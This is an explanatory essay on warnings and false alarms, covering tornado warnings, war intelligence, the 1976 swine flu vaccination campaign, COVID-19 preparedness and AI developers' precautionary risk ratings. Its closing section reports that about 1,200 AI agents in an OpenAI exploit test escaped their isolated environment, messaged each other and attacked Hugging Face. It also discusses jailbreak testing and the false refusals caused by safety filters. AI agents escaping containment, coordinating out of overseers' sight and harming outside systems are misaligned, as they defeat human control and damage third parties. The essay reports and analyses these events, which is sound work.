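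The 58% figure does not work as a general recommendation because it depends on the assumption that compliance equals the threshold, which Roulston and Smith chose for simplicity. They say the real relationship is poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours, and they may remember only recent alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. The tornado studies also suggest that people tolerate false alarms much better than this assumption implies. If only a quarter of those warned took shelter when three-quarters of warnings were false, another small increase in false alarms ought to empty the shelters, but Lim and colleagues found no sign of that.

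Roulston and Smith model rare disasters by making high probabilities less common than low ones. They set compliance equal to the threshold raised to a power, λ, so that people's patience can vary. If λ is zero, everyone always responds, and a larger λ means people are less patient.

Raising the warning threshold helps most when people are only slightly impatient with false alarms and high probabilities are common. With C/L at 0.01 and λ at about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%. At that threshold, 79% of people respond, compared with 40% at a 1% threshold, and the total cost falls by more than half. But for rare events and people with little tolerance for false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the total cost by less than 5%.

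One such case shows why. With λ = 3 and the rarest events that Roulston and Smith plot, the best threshold is about 38%. Only about 5% of people respond to a warning at that level, and the warnings come before only about 11% of the disasters, so they prevent roughly 0.6% of the loss. A lower threshold would do worse because people would ignore the warnings, as would a higher one because forecasts would almost never reach it. If everyone responded, the same forecasts with a 1% threshold would cut the total cost by about 90%, even counting the cost of all the false alarms. When disasters are rare and people are impatient, nearly all the gain comes from getting people to respond rather than from issuing fewer warnings.

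### Warnings of rare catastrophes

The tornado results are about people who hear many warnings and can learn roughly how reliable those warnings are. Warnings of war reach a few officials, perhaps once every few years, which is too rarely for them to learn a false alarm rate. Instead, they remember who was right last time. One spring without war helped Zeira's reputation more than one afternoon without a tornado could help a forecaster's, although a single case is almost no evidence of skill. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger for rare catastrophes than for tornadoes, but there are too few cases to measure it.

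An enemy can also create false alarms deliberately. An army that holds an exercise on the border every year can teach its neighbours to ignore the exercises, and each time it learns how they respond. A defender who raises the warning threshold after every exercise makes a surprise attack easier. A better response is to look for what has changed since the last exercise, such as the number of Syrian missile batteries on the Golan Heights.

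A warning that stops an attack can look like a false alarm, and so can a warning of an attack that the enemy only postpones, as Sadat did in May 1973. Officials who assume a warning was wrong whenever no attack follows will trust the next one too little. The people who gave the warning can just as easily make the opposite mistake, since they can always claim that it worked. Until there is evidence about the enemy's intentions, the record should list the warning's accuracy as unknown.

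Some threats are rare even though alarms for them are common. Dillon, Burns and John (2018) collect several examples in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*, a paper on airport screening. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, where the United States stores uranium. They set off an alarm, but the guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the storage building heard the intruders hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, one of its gas alarms had been set for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. At Massachusetts General Hospital the same year, a patient's heart slowed and stopped over 20 minutes, and none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the alarm.

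These examples show a much stronger effect than the tornado surveys do, though Dillon and colleagues chose them because the alarms had failed, and nobody writes up the nights when a guard went to look. The guards at Y-12 were not wrong about the odds. Suppose the site had 300 false alarms a month and one real intrusion in ten years. Only one alarm in about 36,000 would be real, and a guard could ignore them for a whole career without being caught out. But if checking an alarm takes $20 of a guard's time, checking all 36,000 costs $720,000, which is very little to pay for stopping one theft of bomb-grade uranium. The guards had learned the probability and forgotten the loss. (These intruders wanted only to splash blood on the building in protest.)

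Adding more sensors would have made matters worse at Y-12, because each sensor produces its own false alarms. The site needed a cheap way to check alarms whether or not a bored guard believed them. A second camera on the fence can provide that check, and a reconnaissance flight or a few days of inspections can do the same on a larger scale.

When checking is impossible, the first response can be smaller. On 5 October, for example, Elazar thought war unlikely but ordered troops he already had to reinforce the front. An inexpensive first step can be justified by a weaker warning, and people are less likely to resent it if the threat passes. But it has to be large enough to matter, and Elazar's wasn't. Calling up even some of the reserves that day would have cost more and might have alarmed Egypt and Syria, but it would have put more troops behind the front 24 hours sooner.

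It also helps to be clear about what kind of warning an official is receiving. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study of warning in American intelligence, wants analysts to focus on "possibilities over probabilities". This suits what he calls exploratory warning, which helps governments plan and decide where to spend money, because little is lost if the possibility never comes about. It is poor advice for a warning that asks a prime minister to mobilise an army. A false alarm then costs money and, according to Small Wars Journal, can also damage a country's credibility and diplomatic standing. An official who hears only that an attack is possible will stop listening after two or three quiet seasons.

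Stating the probability of a threat is the remedy with the best experimental support, and it requires no extra resources. If Zeira's critics had said in April 1973 that the chance of war that spring was one in four, the quiet May would not have embarrassed them, because they would have put the chance of peace at three in four. Meir could then have asked in October whether a one-in-four chance of war was still too high a risk to take without calling up the reserves.

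## Swine flu in 1976 and COVID-19

Public health officials have both overestimated and underestimated the threat of a new respiratory virus spreading around the world. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In the decade before 2020, expert panels repeatedly told governments to prepare for a pandemic, but most governments had done too little when COVID-19 arrived. Both cases are easier to judge if we separate the cost of buying protection, which is often low, from the cost of using it, which can be very high.

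### How a small chance became a certainty

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with what looked like ordinary flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu, a virus that had mostly stayed in pigs since the 1920s.

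*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the official review of what followed, explains why this worried the CDC. People under 50 probably had no antibodies to the virus. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts believed that such a change always led to a pandemic. Scientists also thought that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

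By early March there had been one death and 13 confirmed cases, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits. It could clearly pass from person to person. But a more familiar strain had displaced it in the camp, and doctors had found no cases among civilians nearby, at other army camps or abroad.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, though Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, thought one very likely. They did not discuss these estimates at the meeting, but later shared them with Neustadt and Fineberg. Few expected a very severe disease, since antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918, but nobody could rule one out.

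In a memo to the president, David Sencer, the CDC's director, called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and cited the 1918 pandemic. David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability and was told it was "unknown". On 15 March, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". That would have required both a pandemic and severity equal to that of 1918. If the advisers had given each of these the same odds, the chance of both would have been between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 25. Within five days, Mathews was describing that outcome as certain.

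Mathews later explained that "unknown" must mean more than zero, and that this was "enough for action if you know in time". His threshold was lower than the 1% that Suskind attributes to Cheney.

On 24 March, President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists to hear their views directly. The group included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had each developed a polio vaccine. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead with vaccination, and everyone was in favor. He went straight to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child". One of the experts later regretted not telling Ford to hold off on vaccination until the threat was real.

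### The campaign and what it cost

Congress approved the money in April, but insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers against lawsuits, and the makers withheld their doses. In early August an unexplained, deadly pneumonia, soon known as Legionnaires' disease, struck people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was considered a possible cause for four days, until laboratory tests ruled it out. But by 12 August Congress had passed a law that made the government the defendant in any claim over the vaccine.

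Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme. All three had heart conditions, and no one found a link to the vaccine. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. This explanation would have been more reassuring if people had heard it before the campaign started.

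In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, and more cases soon followed. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. By January the CDC estimated the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at about 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. In a fuller national count, Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues (1979) found 532 people who had developed the syndrome after a swine flu shot, though some would have developed it without the shot.

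Stopping the campaign did harm too. Manufacturers had put much of that year's ordinary flu vaccine in the same doses as the swine flu vaccine, so the suspension stopped the use of both. Elderly people couldn't get the ordinary vaccine again until February 1977, after flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home.

The effect on trust is harder to measure. In August 53% of Americans said they intended to get the shot, and the share gradually fell after the Pittsburgh deaths. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that the lasting effect on the general public was small, but said nobody had good information about it. They found much more damage among journalists, doctors and people in Washington. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". They expected people to accuse the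 agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. This prediction was based on interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the studies of tornado warnings.

### Making the vaccine and injecting it

Neustadt and Fineberg found that Sencer had combined several decisions into one. He asked the president to approve manufacture, planning, mass vaccination and surveillance together, "go or no go", within two weeks. Only manufacture had to be decided that quickly, because the vaccine was grown in hens' eggs and the manufacturers had to order them. The government could have bought the vaccine in March, stored it, and decided later whether to use it.

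On 10 March, according to a reporter who was there, Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed a stockpile because a flu shot takes two weeks to give immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a city and then travel by air to the rest of the country. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the army whether it could vaccinate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed this up.

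Blame was also a concern. John Seal, a senior official, recalled that either he or his colleague Harry Meyer had warned Sencer how a stockpile would look if people began to die: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, summarised the meeting's logic in a table with four boxes, covering the outcomes with and without a pandemic and with and without a vaccination programme. The public suffered avoidable harm in only one box, where a pandemic came and there was no programme. This loss function assigns no loss to false alarms, so under it vaccination is the better choice whenever the probability of a pandemic is above zero.

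We can roughly estimate how likely a pandemic had to be to justify vaccinating everyone immediately. Suppose the government has already made the vaccine and must choose between injecting 200 million people now and waiting for a second outbreak. Based on the risks the CDC later estimated, injecting everyone would kill about 100 people and give about 1,800 others non-fatal Guillain-Barré syndrome. Suppose also that a pandemic would be as deadly as the one in 1957, which killed more than 60,000 Americans, and that vaccinating early would save a quarter of those lives, or about 15,000, compared with waiting. Vaccinating now would then save more lives than it took, on average, if the probability of a pandemic were above 0.7%. Counting each non-fatal case of the syndrome as a tenth of a death raises the threshold to nearly 2%.

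The advisers' estimates of 2% to 20% are above both thresholds. On these assumptions, mass vaccination would have been a reasonable bet at the odds most experts gave in March, although Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that it was a mistake without clear evidence of danger. But nobody had to commit to it in March. By October there had been no sign of the virus anywhere in the world for about eight months, and the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without it, so a 5% chance could easily have fallen below 1%.

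Most specialists felt that the odds of a pandemic were dropping every week, but officials had no way to register the change because, as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, a probability described only as "unknown" can't be lowered. In July Ford had asked Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper told him no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. Ford took the answer as settling the matter.

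The threshold also depends on how much harm waiting would do. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had come back. If waiting would have meant losing only 5% of the lives at stake, the threshold is 3.3% when only deaths are counted.

Manufacturing the vaccine, at about $100 million, was much easier to justify. If the vaccine could prevent half of 60,000 deaths, even at a 2% chance of a pandemic the government would pay about $170,000 for each life it could expect to save. Neustadt and Fineberg would have started production at once and made vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They recommend asking Alexander's question when officials won't give probabilities: "What evidence would make us change course, and to what?"

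### The dispute over 2009

A different swine flu virus, H1N1, spread around the world in 2009, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic that June. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared the new president's decision with Ford's, as a choice between neglecting a duty to protect the public and giving people a treatment they didn't need. The virus turned out to be mild for most people. *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* compares the early worldwide count of 18,500 deaths with at least a million in each of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics.

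Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating, and some said it did so to benefit drug companies. Inside Story describes a more careful complaint from two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who rejected that conspiracy theory. They said the WHO had quietly changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before the outbreak, so that a virus no longer had to be completely new or cause widespread severe disease. In their view, it then stuck rigidly to plans it had made for a worse outbreak.

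The WHO replied that its formal definition had always concerned how far a virus spreads, and that the language about severe disease came from a description on its website. In 2011 an outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the review of the 1976 campaign, reported on the WHO's handling of the pandemic. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the organisation for having no consistent way to measure severity. The death toll of 18,500 included only laboratory-confirmed deaths. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated the total at about 285,000, with a range of 152,000 to 575,000.

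Even that is comparable to an ordinary year of seasonal flu, although the people who died in 2009 were much younger. The complaint about drug companies fails on this evidence, but the one about rigid plans holds up fairly well. Several governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, whether the disease was mild or deadly. Officials had treated evidence of spread as evidence of severity, as Mathews did in 1976.

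*The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) finds that news reports, official messages and public beliefs about the 2009 vaccine were still at odds, despite careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons from the 1976 campaign.

### The warnings before COVID-19

In September 2019 a panel of political leaders and health experts, convened by the WHO and the World Bank, published a report on how ready the world was for an epidemic. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) warned of a "very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. The board based these numbers on a repeat of 1918 in a larger and more mobile population. It also judged that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness by spending $1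 to $2 per person a year. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* gives an average of $1.69. (The World Bank's analysts were also among the board's sources, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

The board had reviewed the recommendations that panels made after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. Only a third of countries had the capacities that international health rules require, such as the ability to detect and report outbreaks. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans, but none had fully funded theirs. The G7 had promised four times to help 76 countries build these capacities but had not checked whether it was doing so. In 2021 another independent panel counted at least 11 expert reviews since 2009 and found that governments had never acted on most of the reviews' recommendations.

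The World Bank had set up an insurance scheme to release money early in an outbreak, before it became a pandemic. The conditions for a payout favored the insurers over the patients, and according to the board, the scheme wasn't working because its designers had made them too strict.

COVID-19 was a miss in the same sense as the attacks of September 2001. Specialists rated the danger as high, but governments budgeted for it as a minor problem. The cry-wolf effect may have contributed, since the previous pandemic had been mild. But the board blames a "cycle of panic and neglect" that would occur even if every warning were accurate, because governments spend during an emergency and forget about it afterwards.

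Governments have a partial excuse. The board did not say how likely the pandemic was or over what period to expect it, so a finance minister could not compare the threat with other spending needs. The disease that arrived was also less deadly than the one the board had warned about.

Excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) are the best measure of COVID-19's toll because many countries tested too few people. In 2022 the WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 (range 13.3 to 16.6 million). A paper in *The Lancet* the same year estimated 18.2 million for the same period (range 17.1 to 19.6 million). The ranges don't overlap, which suggests that at least one was too narrow. Both estimates used models to fill in figures for countries that keep poor records of deaths.

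Estimates of the economic loss vary more. In October 2020 the International Monetary Fund expected the world to lose $28 trillion of output by 2025. By January 2022 it expected a loss of $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. Global Citizen reported in 2020 that the monitoring board estimated $11 trillion already spent and another $10 trillion in expected losses. Adding these two amounts probably overstates the cost, because much of the spending was relief that moved money from taxpayers to people who had lost their income.

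### How much preparation had to achieve

The board said it would take 500 years to spend as much on preparedness as the world was losing to COVID-19. This is roughly right at its later, higher figure of $5 per person a year, or $39 billion for 7.8 billion people. But the comparison shows only that preparation would pay for itself if such a pandemic came once in 500 years and preparation prevented the entire loss, which nobody expects it to do.

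The cost-loss rule can account for partial protection. The table applies it to the lower economic loss of $13.8 trillion and shows how likely a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would have to be in any one year for the spending to be worthwhile.

| Share of the loss that preparation prevents | At $2 per person ($15.6 billion a year) | At $5 per person ($39 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **All of it** | 0.1% | 0.3% |
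| **A quarter** | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| **A tenth** | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| **A hundredth** | 11% | 28% |

The world has had two respiratory pandemics this deadly in about a century, in 1918 and 2020, which suggests a chance of around 2% a year. At that rate, preparation had to prevent about 6% of the loss to be worth $2 per person, and about 14% to be worth $5.

The calculation assumes that every country pays every year, including the quiet years when governments usually stop paying. It understates the value of preparation because it leaves out deaths and the benefit of stopping smaller epidemics. Valuing each of the 14.9 million deaths the WHO estimated at $1 million would roughly double the loss and halve the shares of it that preparation had to prevent to justify its cost. But two pandemics are a very small sample, and the true annual chance could be well below 2%.

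The most important assumption is that preparation works, and the evidence for that is mixed. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries by preparedness, put the United States first and Britain second, and both later had high death rates. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that preparedness scores did not predict how many people caught the virus, while trust in government and in other people did. But Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths, after allowing for the age of each population and for unreported deaths.

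The monitoring board credits earlier preparation with helping Nigeria control Ebola quickly in 2014, and South Korea contained a possible outbreak of MERS, a more lethal relative of COVID-19, in 2018. Both countries could still stop these outbreaks at the first few cases, but COVID-19 was harder to contain because it spread before people had symptoms.

Preparation would have been worthwhile if it had prevented 6 per cent of the $13.8 trillion in damage, or about $800 billion. Better laboratories, stockpiles of masks and plans for rapid testing probably would not have prevented most of the damage in 2020, but they could have saved that much by shortening the worst of the disruption or by letting some countries avoid it. The case for spending $2 per person looks strong, and the case for $5 is reasonable but depends more on how well the money is spent.

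That calculation is for the world as a whole, but a poor country that pays for its own surveillance shares the benefit with everyone else. The board notes that such countries would rather spend their limited World Bank funds on other needs. If each government must pay for its own preparation, countries will therefore prepare too little, even if every finance minister understands the calculation.

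### Emergency measures

Once the virus was spreading, governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home. These measures cost far more than preparation, and researchers disagree about how many lives they saved. Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that they prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Their model attributed the whole fall in infections to government measures, although many people would have stayed at home anyway. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke (2022) combined earlier studies and concluded that lockdowns in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2%. Critics objected to how they chose and weighted the studies.

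The economic cost of the restrictions is also uncertain. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) used mobile phone data to compare American businesses across borders where the rules differed. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the drop, and fear of the virus explained most of the rest. If that holds elsewhere, attributing the whole recession to the restrictions would greatly overstate their cost. Attributing the whole fall in infections to them likewise overstates their benefit.

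School closures are a clearer case of harm from the measures themselves, since most children could not attend a closed school. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. In 2021 the World Bank, UNESCO and UNICEF warned that the children affected could lose $17 trillion in lifetime earnings. This projection covers decades, but it is larger than the International Monetary Fund's estimate of all the output lost by 2024. People who counted only the deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 made Stallones's mistake of giving no weight to the cost of acting.

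A warning that justifies preparation may therefore fall far short of justifying a closure. Suppose, again leaving out deaths, that an emergency measure costs $1 trillion worldwide and prevents a tenth of the $13.8 trillion loss. It is worth taking only if the chance of a pandemic is above 72%. For preparation that costs $2 per person and prevents the same share, the threshold is about 1%. If the emergency measure prevents only a twentieth of the loss, it isn't worth taking even when a pandemic is certain. Counting the lives it saves could reverse that result, but governments would have to do the calculation for each measure and repeat it as the evidence changed. Closing a nightclub and closing a primary school cause very different harms, and a closure that makes sense for three weeks while hospitals find more beds may not make sense for a year.

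A government that has skipped the cheap measures also has fewer choices in an emergency. Without enough tests to find who is infected, it has to restrict everyone or almost no one. Preparation reduces the cost of responding to a real threat. It also reduces the cost of a false alarm, because officials can take a small step while they find out more.

In 2020, governments did separate the decision to make vaccines from the decision to use them. The United States paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines while trials were still under way, but regulators did not allow the public to have them until the results came in that December. Some of the money bought doses that Americans never used, including AstraZeneca's, which US regulators never approved. This kind of false alarm is worth paying for, because the government bought some vaccine it didn't need but didn't inject anyone with it.

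## AI risk ratings and incidents in 2025 and 2026

AI companies face something like the vaccine decision of 1976 each time they build a more capable model. They can add safeguards before they know whether the model is dangerous, or wait for better evidence. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, usually added safeguards early when they feared that customers might misuse a model, but they were slower to guard against what their models might do during the companies' own tests. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on a computer, got out of an OpenAI test and broke into another company's systems.

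### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie the safeguards a model must have to what the model can do. Each policy sets capability thresholds for a few dangerous abilities. For example, Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons describes a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. Anthropic tests each new model, and any model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards in place before release.

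Tests often don't show whether a model has reached the threshold for stronger safeguards. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must add those safeguards if the model has reached the threshold or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A model that nobody has shown to be safe therefore gets a precautionary rating, with the same protections as a model known to be dangerous.

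The rule makes sense because the usual tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. Many consist of expert questions about laboratory work. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but one that answers them well might still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, every dangerous model would pass the test, and 80% of harmless models would pass it too. Failing would clear the model, but passing would raise the probability that it is dangerous only from 10% to about 12%. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, so the company can't rule out the danger. A more realistic test, in which people use the model in a real laboratory, takes months.

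But "cannot rule out" covers a 30% chance as well as a 0.3% chance, and the cost-loss rule may lead to different actions for the two. Officials in 1976 had the same problem with the "unknown" probability of swine flu. Anthropic did say that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found the model to be below the threshold, but without a stated probability, outsiders can't check whether a company's precautionary ratings are well calibrated.

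### From GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI was holding back models years before it had a formal policy. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse". By then two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built their own copy for about $50,000, which showed that withholding a model protects the public only until someone else can build one. The danger turned out to be smaller than OpenAI had feared, and the delay did little harm.

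Anthropic gave its first precautionary rating of this kind in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, to Claude Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. Earlier that year, it had decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its newest model, didn't need ASL-3. It prepared the ASL-3 safeguards anyway because it thought a model in the near future might need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the ordinary level, according to the document that accompanied Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

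The ASL-3 safeguards are narrowly aimed at stopping people from using the model to build weapons of mass destruction. Automatic filters called classifiers check what users type and what the model writes, and block exchanges that would help someone build such a weapon. The company also pays people to find ways around the filters. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run the model without any filters.

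In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and use other tools, as a "High" risk in biology. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had treated as High in that field.

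The framework's level above High is Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it could act on a computer.

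Evidence for the warning came 25 days later, on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert testers also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards.

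OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and judged the results, so the results are not independent confirmation. A company may also want to advertise how powerful its product is, as critics said OpenAI did with GPT-2. But the rating brought delays and restrictions that OpenAI would have preferred to avoid. On the evidence it published, the August warning was not a false alarm about what Astra could do, and if OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have worked on the model for more weeks under weaker protection.

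### A trial with 153 novices

The biology ratings are harder to judge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave laboratory work to 153 people with very little experience of it. The volunteers worked in four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4, and the safety classifiers were off.

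Both groups attempted five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and the people who marked the results didn't know which group had produced them. On the main measure, four of the 77 volunteers with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

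At first sight, this makes the 2025 ratings look like false alarms. The volunteers were similar to the people Anthropic's threshold describes, since 81% were undergraduates. They had Anthropic's highest-rated model without its filters and did no better than people with a search engine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because much of the skill comes from watching how a technique is done.

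But nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They badly overestimated how many people would succeed, but the ratio of their predictions, 2.25, is inside the interval.

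Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is about 2.4 times as likely if the models make no difference as if they double the odds. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give "no difference" about a 70% chance. That is a meaningful shift, but a company that must rule out the danger would need more evidence.

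Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models, a gap that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

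A factor of 1.4 could matter if it applied to a catastrophe. Suppose that novices had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, using the lower estimate of $13.8 trillion. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add about $550 million a year to the expected loss. At the top of the factor's range, the addition would be about $2.2 billion, and at the bottom the models would reduce the expected loss by making novices less successful. The starting probability is invented and could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. The example only shows that a "modest" effect in a trial is not necessarily safe to ignore.

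The trial also differed from a real attempt. The organisers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting it into separate tasks. But 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might use the tools better. Newer models will probably give more useful advice too. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and no one seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Their evidence bears fairly directly on the ratings of 2025, but it does not justify cancelling the precautions on models released a year later.

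### What the precautions cost

A false alarm about a model does harm through the safeguards it prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 filters may block some legitimate questions and describes the extra computing as "moderate", but gives no rates. In an earlier test, reported in early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that a similar set of filters raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running it by about 24%.

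At that rate, the filters would wrongly refuse about 3,800 of every million requests. Suppose one request in a million came from someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, and each wrong refusal cost a user $10 in lost time. Blocking the serious attempt would then cost $38,000. If the block reliably stopped the attacker, it would be worth the cost as long as the attempt had more than about a 1 in 360 million chance of causing another COVID-19. If 99 in 100 attackers would get the same help from a different model, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 3.6 million, which is still very low.

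The losses from wrong refusals are therefore small compared with the benefit of preventing a pandemic, even though almost every refusal is a false alarm. The calculation doesn't account for refusals that may cost a vaccine researcher far more than $10. It also omits the extra computing, which is probably the larger expense because it applies to every request. Neither omission seems likely to change the result if the filters make any real difference to an attacker.

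Cybersecurity is a harder case because defenders looking for flaws ask for much the same help as attackers. Any filter that stops most attackers will also stop many defenders, unless the company knows who its customers are. OpenAI therefore gave access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first. While other defenders wait, flaws they might have found remain unfixed, so the restriction can make some attacks easier. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this effect.

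According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Astra's safeguards may also wrongly flag work unrelated to security, especially long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. OpenAI expects the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it eventually wants. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task stops for businesses that connect their own software to the model.

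OpenAI's published figures make it hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety comes from better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could achieve that by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also refuses harmless requests less often than Sol does. If that is true of cybersecurity requests too, Astra has improved in discrimination and not only lowered its threshold for refusing. The evidence so far comes from OpenAI's own tests.

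### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was working out how to protect the public from its models, a different danger was developing in its own research systems. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computer environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

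*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had discovered a way to communicate and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI.

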